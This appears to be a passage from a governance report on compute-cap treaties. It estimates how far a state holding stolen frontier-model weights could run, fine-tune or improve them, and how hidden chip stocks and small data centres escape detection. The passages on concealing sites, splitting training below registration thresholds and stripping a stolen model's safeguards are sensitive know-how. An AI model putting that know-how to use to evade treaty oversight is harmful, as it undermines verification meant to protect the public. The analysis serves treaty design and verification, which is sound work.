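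### Scale and access

A ceiling on chips limits how much B can do with the stolen model but hardly affects whether B can use it, because the example model fits on 13 chips and any plausible ceiling for a state would be higher than 16. Those 13 chips would even fit within the groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. In a day, 16 chips can produce enough tokens for about 23 attempts at AISI's simulated attack.

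Inspectors could in principle monitor what each copy of a model does, but the most promising method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies on security that keeps the weights inside a monitored data centre, so it doesn't work for a stolen copy. The protection provided by the cap on chips then depends on how many copies a particular harm requires.

| Use of the stolen model | Copies needed | Effect of a ceiling on chips |
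|---|---|---|
| Advice on making a biological or chemical weapon | One or a few | Almost none |
| One cyberattack | A few | Almost none |
| Cyberattacks on thousands of targets at once | Thousands | Some, if the ceiling is low |
| Replacing an AI company's researchers | Thousands to tens of thousands | Some, if the ceiling is low |
| Reading a large population's messages | Hundreds of thousands or more | Considerable |
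| Replacing much of a country's workforce | Hundreds of millions | Strong |

In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) similarly thinks that limits on computation help against mass surveillance and drone swarms, which become more harmful as they grow, but that someone designing a deadly pathogen might need very little.

Suppose a government wants to use the model for mass surveillance, reading 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) a day from each of a billion people. Reading those 10 trillion tokens a day would occupy about 230,000 H100s. A ceiling of 100,000 H100s would prevent this, but a ceiling of 1.5 million, China's share in the earlier example of a freeze, would not. The government could also use a smaller model, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which activates only eight billion parameters when it reads. With the chips again running at 10% of their rated speed, the job would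 then take fewer than 20,000 H100s.

A cap on chips would restrict a thief's economic use of a stolen model more than any other use. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, China could run the equivalent of between 320,000 and 5.4 million workers, compared with its human workforce of more than 700 million. The United States, with ten times as many chips, could run ten times as many copies of the same model. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price when selling access to a stolen model.

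Replacing a research workforce takes far fewer chips than replacing a national one. Between 1,000 and 20,000 H100-equivalents might be enough to replace the researchers at an AI company that has a few thousand of them, if the model could do their jobs. That is about 1% of China's ceiling under the freeze, or less, so the ceiling would do little to stop B from acquiring a large staff of artificial researchers, although their experiments would also need chips.

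### Ord's argument about the value of stolen weights

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights are worth less if AI companies improve results by using more computation on each answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. In his example, training stops growing but the computation per answer grows a hundredfold. A thief who wants to use the model on a large scale then saves little by stealing the weights, because most of the total cost comes from running the model.

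Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. This agrees with the two million calculated above for 100,000 H100s. But if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

Ord also gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference computation improves performance about as much as a 10<sup>0.7</sup>-fold, or roughly fivefold, increase in training computation. Suppose A has ten times as many chips as B and both run the same stolen model on the same number of tasks. A can use ten times as much computation on each task, so its copies would perform about as well as a model trained with five times as much computation. Unequal ceilings could therefore give A better results as well as more copies, even though both states have identical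 weights.

Ord (2025) gives a later, more cautious version of the argument in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Ord expects heavier inference to reduce the value of securing weights only "somewhat", with an important exception. A thief who wants answers to only a few questions, such as how to make a chemical or biological weapon, can use a lot of compute on each. This makes more models dangerous to steal, because the extra inference can raise a weaker model to the level required.

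Ord's argument also depends on companies doing the extra computation when customers use the model. They can do it during training instead, by having a model work for a long time on hard problems and then training its successor to reach the same answers quickly. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It used a slow search to find better moves than its network chose without searching, then trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the cycle. A thief who steals the resulting weights gets the benefit of that computation without having to repeat it. Companies use both approaches, so Ord's argument applies to only part of what makes a model valuable.

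### How much more inference helps

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, tested up to 12 leading models with much larger token budgets than usual. They let the models submit an answer, reconsider and try again. The table shows how much the average score rose on five of their tests.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points |
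|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the starting budgets were large. Extra computation more clearly failed to help with medical advice, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The mathematics result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

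Cyberattacks benefit more from larger token budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no special skill needed from the operator. AISI later found that when the budget was twenty times larger, the best models could complete longer cyber tasks 80% of the time, with the length rising from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, which supports Ord's view that computation at inference is becoming more important.

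Returns diminish as the token budget grows. On cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by roughly the same amount, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens helps about as much as going from 5 to 10 million but takes ten times as many extra tokens. This favours the state with fewer chips, because A has to use far more tokens than B to do modestly better. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests with a maximum score, on which a developer with a slowly growing inference budget eventually catches up with a richer one. On a measure without a maximum, such as the number of tasks completed, the gap can last.

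A ceiling also does not prevent B from using a lot of compute on a particular task. Sixteen H100s can process 100 million tokens in about three and a half hours. B can match A's effort on its most important targets by leaving less important work undone, so Ord's argument mostly applies to how many tasks B can do well.

The cost of inference is an even weaker barrier for small groups. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost of running that model at $0.30 per million tokens, or about $300 per billion. Even if a stolen model were 20 times as expensive to run, a billion tokens would cost only $6,000. By 2026, such prices cast doubt on a prediction in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, that terrorists who stole a frontier model would struggle to pay for much output. The post's other prediction, that the state with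 more chips would outcompete a rival with the same model, has held up better.

### Cheaper tokens and smaller models

If better algorithms keep making inference about three times as efficient each year, as *The Price of Progress* estimated, in two years 10,000 chips will do as much inference as about 90,000 do today.

A thief can use only some of these improvements. Some come from better software, which also works on a stolen model. Patel and colleagues found that software updates had doubled the output of B200 chips at some speeds in about four months, though output from the older H200 hardly changed in one common setup because engineers had already tuned it well. Other improvements are part of a model's design. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V4's new way of handling long texts cut the computation per token by 73% and the working memory by 90% compared with the previous version. If B's stolen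 weights were trained without that design, B would have to retrain the model or steal a newer one to use it.

B can also compress the stolen model by storing its weights less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the example model takes 500 GB and fits on seven H100s instead of 13. Compression can make a model slightly worse, although DeepSeek now releases models with many 4-bit weights.

Small models may weaken the ceiling more than any of this. DeepSeek reports that before post-training, V4.1-Flash was about as good at reasoning and coding as V4-Pro, with a third as many parameters and a quarter as many active ones. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters to generate each token, which takes less than a sixth as much computation as the example model needs, so the same chips could run about six times as many copies.

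Large models still outperform V4.1-Flash on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports that the large version of the previous model performs much better on factual knowledge than the small one, and attributes the gap to size. A thief who wants specialised scientific help would therefore still have reason to steal a large model, and would need only a few copies.

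For many other purposes, people can use a public model instead of stealing one. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running that small public model on four AMD accelerators of a type released in 2021, together equivalent to about 1.5 H100s. They served 64 users at once, at about 21 tokens per second per user. The model is better at mathematics and programming than the best open model before the V4 series. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that small models can approach the performance of larger ones, within limits, when given more computation at inference, so malicious users may turn to public models instead of closed ones. Heavy inference, which Ord sees as a burden on the thief, also gives people with ordinary hardware a way to make up for a weaker model.

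Puri tested how little hardware some harms require. Using data on more than 5,000 public models, he found that the model size needed for a given moderate score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated how much computation real disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaigns would have needed if the attackers had used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten NVIDIA V100s, a chip from 2017, would be enough for every campaign he studied, and all ten would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that such small models are good enough for all of these campaigns. The ordinary business and academic jobs he examined, such as predicting protein structures, used more computation than the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

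## How far a thief with capped chips can improve a stolen model

State B may also want a better model than the one it stole. Improving a model takes computation, and a simple formula gives the time:

time = FLOP needed / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. In the notes to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s, the largest group that the draft leaves unmonitored. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit precision, at which an H100 is twice as fast as at 16 bits. A job of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP then takes

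10<sup>22</sup> / (16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or 7.3 days. A job of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, takes a hundred times as long, or about two years. The owners of such a group would therefore find it impractical to reach the prohibited size.

### Training times under three ceilings

A state's ceiling would be far higher than 16 chips. On the same assumptions, larger stocks of H100s give these times:

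| Chips | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.8 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.8 months |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

With a million chips, B could finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the threshold of the loosest published ban, in about 12 days. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is 2–3 million H100-equivalents if the world had 20 million. A ceiling could therefore leave a whole country with half as many chips as one company and still barely slow training by a thief or anyone else. Under Plan A's American limit for 2032, 1% of the allowed chips would finish the same run in less than six hours.

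B would probably take somewhat longer than the table shows. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, every run in the table takes 2.5 times as long. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes only 15–35% utilisation for the first stage of training, usually at 16 bits. At 16 bits and 25% utilisation, the 12 days become about seven weeks. B would also need some of its chips for other work, and would have to connect the rest closely enough to train one model. With these problems, training could take months instead of weeks, but probably not years.

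A cap on chips has to be very low to cause a long delay. Leading developers' training runs can already take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). A cap would have to stretch a three-month run to 15 months to delay it by a year.

| Size of run | Ceiling that adds a year, at 8 bits and 50% utilisation | Ceiling that adds a year, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation |
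|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 26 chips | 64 chips |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2,600 chips | 6,400 chips |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 26,000 chips | 64,000 chips |

Even a ceiling of 64,000 chips is about 4% of the 1.5 million that China would keep under the freeze in the earlier example. If the United States accepted the same ceiling, it would give up more than 99% of its chips. Better algorithms would also shorten the delay. If they cut the computation needed to a third each year, B could wait a year and then start a run a third as large. Each further year of delay would therefore require a ceiling about a third as high.

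A ceiling of 1.5 million chips adds a year to much larger runs of roughly 2–6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. It could delay a very large successor to the stolen model, but it does little to delay models near the thresholds in today's treaty drafts.

### Fine-tuning

B may not need to train a new model, because it can fine-tune the stolen one. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For A's model, which took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, 1% is 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. 10,000 H100s running at 16 bits and 40% utilisation would finish a job of that size in 15 days, and one a hundredth as large in three and a half hours. The cap would have to be about 320 chips for the larger job to take 15 months.

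No plausible national ceiling would therefore stop B from removing the model's safeguards or adapting it to military tasks. But fine-tuning on a modest set of examples mostly redirects abilities the model already has, so B would need to do more to get a generally stronger model.

One way to improve a stolen model is to continue the first stage of training on specialised data. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding-tool company Cursor did this with Kimi K2.5, another developer's model. Cursor trained it further on a large set of data, mostly code, then on longer texts, then briefly on examples of coding tasks, and finally with reinforcement learning. In tests on a smaller model, Cursor's researchers found that the additional training on code also improved the results of the later reinforcement learning. A thief could evidently build a specialised product in the same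 way without repeating the original training, although Cursor had skilled staff and a great deal of suitable data.

### Large-scale reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve an already trained model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all of its models' gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If B stole a comparable base model, it could in principle improve it in the same way, although OpenAI also had its own methods, training tasks and researchers.

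Reinforcement learning used to take little computation compared with the first stage of training. As late as July 2025, Barnett wrote in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that post-training generally used much less, citing a 2023 study, but warned that this might change. Newer figures for post-training are considerably higher.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million chip-hours in one complete development pipeline, or 17% of the total computation, not counting the generation of some training data. The paper predicts that this share will grow because models that reason at length produce more text per attempt. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looks for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20%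 for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not continue at the same rate.

Post-training can apparently take more than half of the computation used to train a model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Cursor used more computation to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. According to the blog, no other developer is known to have plainly said this about its own model.

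The next table applies these shares to the stolen model, counting A's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the part of the total that B doesn't have to repeat. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because much of the work is generating text. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% utilisation, and the table uses 10% at 16-bit precision.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of the total | FLOP that B needs | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
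|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.3 years | 3.9 months | 12 days |
| 28% | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6.2 years | 7.5 months | 23 days |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16 years | 1.6 years | 58 days |

The times would double at 5% utilisation and halve at 20%. A ceiling of 100,000 chips would therefore delay this kind of improvement by months or years, and a ceiling of a million would delay it by weeks. The 100,000-chip ceiling would hardly affect fine-tuning.

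B may be short of practice tasks as well as chips. Epoch AI thinks companies with little computing power will probably have to build their own tasks, and a thief who takes only the weights would have to do the same.

### Using the stolen model as a researcher

B could also have the stolen model look for better training methods and then build its own successor. Models can already do part of this work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But they note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete, and that the productivity gains so far are too small to make AI progress self-reinforcing.

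*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of chips in this work: running the AI researchers, running their experiments and training the resulting models. B has to divide one capped stock among all three. The earlier estimates of copies showed that even a tightly limited state could run many AI researchers, but it is much less clear whether they would have enough chips for their experiments.

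Human researchers already use most of their companies' chips for experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. If B needed a similar amount of experimentation, developing a successor would take more than twice as much computation as the final run alone. Stolen methods might reduce the amount of experimentation needed. MiniMax used a larger share for final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that learns from the leaders, but Z.ai did not, and three companies are too few to show whether such learning reduces experimentation.

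### Whether scarce experiments would hold the research back

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, consider it possible that AI could dramatically speed up its own development without additional chips once it can do all the research. The outcome depends partly on a quantity called the returns to research effort, *r*. Better algorithms increase the effective number of AI researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1, because the growing difficulty of finding ideas then outweighs the gain in researchers.

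Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill derived from historical data on three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

A shortage of chips for experiments is one of the things that could get in the way, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computation. They combine research computation *K* and research labour *L* into a single measure of effective research effort:

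*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

Here γ is the weight on computation. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for fewer chips, for instance by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and B increases its research labour a thousandfold without getting more chips. If σ is 2.58, effective effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it can at most double, and if σ is zero, it doesn't rise.

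Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more computation for each employee. Using raw computation, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean labour could replace computation quite easily. But the best models also grew, so each experiment near their scale became more expensive. When they counted these experiments instead of raw computation, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, having a thousand times as many AI researchers would add nothing without more large experiments.

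The two results conflict, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also lacked direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it.

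Barnett's study gives a more direct reason to doubt that a ceiling would stop B's researchers. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft agreement, listed 36 innovations used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation was used to develop each one. Researchers with no more than eight H100s could still have developed about half of them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which one H100 could now do in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training, because they made the same calculations run more efficiently and researchers only had to test that they worked.

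However, the computing speed that researchers used for these innovations roughly doubled each year, and Barnett projects that the median in 2028 will be around 1,000 H100s. With 100,000 chips, B could still run a hundred such experiments at once. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and the MIRI draft also restricts research because of the same concern.

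The figures leave out much of the computation a research programme needs. Published papers seldom report failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often doesn't test it at large scale. Barnett also had no data on the leading closed laboratories or on post-training. But the figures may also overstate some needs, because researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more efficiently than past researchers did.

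Large-scale testing matters most if the best ideas work only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The transformer shows how both sides can be partly right, since a few chips were enough to invent it but a developer needs many more to get its full benefit.

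Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the growth of AI agents' "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agents can complete with a given reliability. In their model, this growth must be proportional to the growth of computation, so a state with a fixed stock of chips would eventually make little progress. But the model assumes from the start that software alone cannot accelerate progress, and the paper gives only limited experimental evidence that computation is the bottleneck.

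The experience of Chinese companies fits the view that chips matter. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks that clever methods, copied ideas and distillation together probably can't make up for a gap that large. But those companies relied mainly on human researchers, and a state with a stolen model that could do the research itself would not have to rely on them as much.

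### What a smaller stock does in either case

The dispute matters more for how fast both states could progress than for B's position relative to A. AI labour and experiments both require chips, so if B has a tenth as many chips as A and divides them in the same way, it has a tenth as much of each. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, B's effective research effort is then a tenth of A's for any value of σ, as long as AI does nearly all the work and both states start with the same model and methods.

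If B has a tenth as many chips as A, its progress may be less than ten times slower, because large research teams duplicate some of their work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much computing power would make AI-driven progress about five times faster. By this estimate, if A needed a year to reach some level of ability, B would need about five years with a tenth as many chips, or 25 years with a hundredth.

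Unequal ceilings could therefore preserve much of A's lead after a theft, even if chips are not a severe bottleneck. But a lead measured as a ratio may be short in calendar time. If A's research sped up enough to make a year's progress in five weeks, B would need only about six months to make the same progress. A treaty meant to keep everyone's progress slow would need either much lower ceilings or limits on the research itself.

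### Plan A's estimates of what would leak

So far B has stolen the whole model. The AI Futures Project has also estimated how much progress a secret project could use under three arrangements that Plan A might adopt. Under "total research transparency", developers would publish nearly all their code and algorithms but keep the weights and some data secret. Under "filtered transparency", research would stay inside a secure area, and auditors could release partly censored reports from it. "Algorithmic security" would also stop researchers from leaving or communicating with the outside.

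The estimates of usable progress are 38%, 24% and 7% respectively. They assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training computation. A thief gets the benefit of that computation by stealing weights, so the total should be

0.5 × (share of algorithms and data leaked) + 0.5 × (share of weights leaked).

The published table labels 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares of algorithmic and data progress "defended", but they must be the shares that leak. With that reading, the formula gives totals of 38.5%, 24% and 7%, which match the published ones. Taking the label literally gives about 22%, 27% and 43%, which would mean the most secretive arrangement leaks the most. The project's separate explanation of the three arrangements also describes these figures as the fraction leaked.

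The same table puts the share of weights defended at 90%, 99% and 99.9%, and there the label is accurate. But averaging works poorly for weights, because a thief with a tenth of a model's weights usually has nothing that works. Algorithms are different because they can leak one idea at a time, and a rival can use each idea as it arrives. For weights, it makes more sense to read 90% as a nine-in-ten chance that they stay safe, and to calculate the outcomes with and without a theft separately.

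| Arrangement | Published average | If the weights stay safe | If a thief takes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 34% | 84% |
| Filtered transparency | 24% | 24% | 74% |
| Algorithmic security | 7% | 7% | 57% |

Under algorithmic security, a single theft would raise the usable share from 7% to more than half. Even these higher figures understate what the thief has on the first day, because the stolen weights already reflect better algorithms and data. The thief can use all of the current model's abilities without knowing the methods that produced them. Not knowing those methods is a handicap only when the thief tries to build the next model.

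The chance that at least one model is stolen also grows as developers train more models. If each of ten models independently had a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one would be about 65%. At 1% each it would be about 10%, and at 0.1% about 1%. The AI Futures Project doesn't specify whether its figures apply to one model, one year or the whole period of the deal. Its staff call the estimates of leaked algorithms very rough, note that they are not security experts, and would like security experts to make forecasts for specific periods.

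## How chips escape a cap, compared with how weights escape

A cap on chips should hold up better against theft than a limit on who may have a model, mainly because a thief can copy stolen weights but not stolen chips. Someone who diverts 1% of a country's chips gets only 1% of its computing power, while someone who copies a model's weights once has the whole model and can make unlimited further copies.

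Suppose guards stop 90% of attempts to steal weights or smuggle chips. If thieves try 20 times to steal a set of weights, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%, and one success gives them the complete weights. If smugglers send 20 shipments, each with 0.1% of the world's chips, about two arrive, carrying a total of 0.2% of the world's chips. The guards therefore limit chip losses to about a tenth of what smugglers send, but they only delay the theft of the weights.

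Stolen chips are also easier to notice and recover than stolen weights. An owner who takes an inventory can see that chips are gone, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Hidden chips need electricity and cooling, and they eventually wear out. Inspectors can seize or destroy any chips they find, but nobody can be sure they have found every copy of a file.

However, a small share of a large stock can still be a lot of computing power. One per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 is 200,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Someone who diverted 1% of the world's chips by the end of 2025 would have about twice the computing power OpenAI had two years earlier. If the world's stock grows to 200 million, 1% will be 2 million, more than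 the 1.74 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Hidden chips undermine a training-run cap too, because a state can use them for undeclared training runs, so smuggling is not a reason to prefer that cap. How effective a chip-stock cap is still depends on smuggling, though, and the evidence on hidden chips is poor.

### Chips that nobody has located

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership figures, in which 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips have no named owner (counted in H100-equivalents, not physical chips). Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million belong to other owners, including some known smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

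The bound is very rough. The untraced chips probably have many different holders, so a single hidden cluster of a million is unlikely. But a state could hide chips that belong to a well-known company, and knowing the owner wouldn't reveal that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chipmakers' sales to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its figures don't show where the chips are or who uses them. The Chinese figure also leaves out smuggled chips, which are presumably still counted under their first buyers.

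Governments could do better than outside researchers, partly because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors with access to those five companies' records could account for most of the stock fairly quickly, and would then spend most of their time on the rest.

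Newer data show where chips go but not how many remain untraced. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and that the capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. The untraced chips of 2025 are therefore a shrinking share of the total, though their number has not fallen.

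Many chips are also in transit at any given time. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 16 million were operating, assuming chips take about three months to go into service. The other 4 million would be nearly three times China's ceiling of 1.5 million in the earlier freeze example. An opening declaration would therefore have to cover warehouses and lorries as well as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that theft during transport becomes a more serious danger when fewer chips are needed for a violation.

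### Why small sites are hard to find

Large data centres are easy to spot from above because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers, but the building may cover about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American data in which 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

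The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, except for the power of the largest site, which comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Known data centres worldwide at or above that power | Detection by satellite, without deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | No estimate | Reliable |
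| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Almost none |

The main evidence for the 10 MW boundary is a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found all the data centres above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites, but they don't publish what they can do.

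Electricity records are similarly limited. A power company can see a constant load of 10 MW, but factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. American officials have identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A hidden site using 0.1 MW would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Electricity records are still useful alongside satellite images, because they can show that a normal-looking building is using an abnormal amount of power.

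All of these estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They say this is the most uncertain part of their analysis because researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment.

Inspectors can also use company records and human sources. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the records of the companies that supply them. It also suggests checking declared sites for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and official interviews, as highly feasible within a year.

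These methods make it risky to spread chips over many small sites. Suppose a state hides 100,000 chips, and a leak has a 1% chance of exposing each site in a given year. With 100 sites of 1,000 chips, the chance that at least one is exposed that year is about 63%, and with 1,000 sites of 100 chips it is almost 100%. The real difference is probably smaller, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces. Finding one site doesn't reveal the others, though it gives inspectors a reason to search.

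MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on this reasoning. It found that someone could evade the MIRI draft by training one model across many groups of chips, each too small to require registration. The draft already prohibited this, but the owner of one such group could deny being part of anything larger. MIRI therefore proposed also requiring registration for any group with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model and require five times as many groups. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the project.

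The new rule does much less to stop someone from running a stolen model. The example trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB, so it still fits in a group that nobody has to register. Copies of the model also don't need to exchange data, so an inspector who found one group would have less evidence leading to the others.

Searching for hidden chips should get easier with time if the treaty also controls new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors would then need to find only the chips that existed when the treaty began. Those chips would also wear out without being replaced. If they last five years, a state would lose most of its hidden computing power within about that time, but any weights it had stolen would still be usable.

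### Estimates of hidden stocks

The AI Futures Project has published three figures that are easy to confuse. They measure different things, as the table shows.

| What the figure measures | Share of the world's computing power | If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents | If the world has 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips that the two governments fail to locate | 1.5% | 300,000 | 3 million |
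| Computing power that a competent secret Chinese project could divert (median estimate) | 0.5% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| The secret project in one version of the scenario | 0.25% | 50,000 | 500,000 |

The first figure is what remains after the governments have found 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project would not have all of these remaining chips, since some would be idle, forgotten or held by small owners. Alexander cautiously assumes in *Introducing Plan A* that China hides 1.5% of its computing power and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

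Alexander uses the 1.5% figure first for all existing chips and then for China's, and the difference matters. In the earlier example, China has 1.5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% of China's stock is 22,500, while 1.5% of the world's stock is 300,000.

The second figure, half a per cent of the world's total, estimates what a capable government could divert if it tried. In the example, where the world's total is 20 million, that would be 100,000, or nearly 7% of China's stock. The project thinks the American government could probably divert a similar amount, but has studied this less closely. It also considers it possible that neither government would try.

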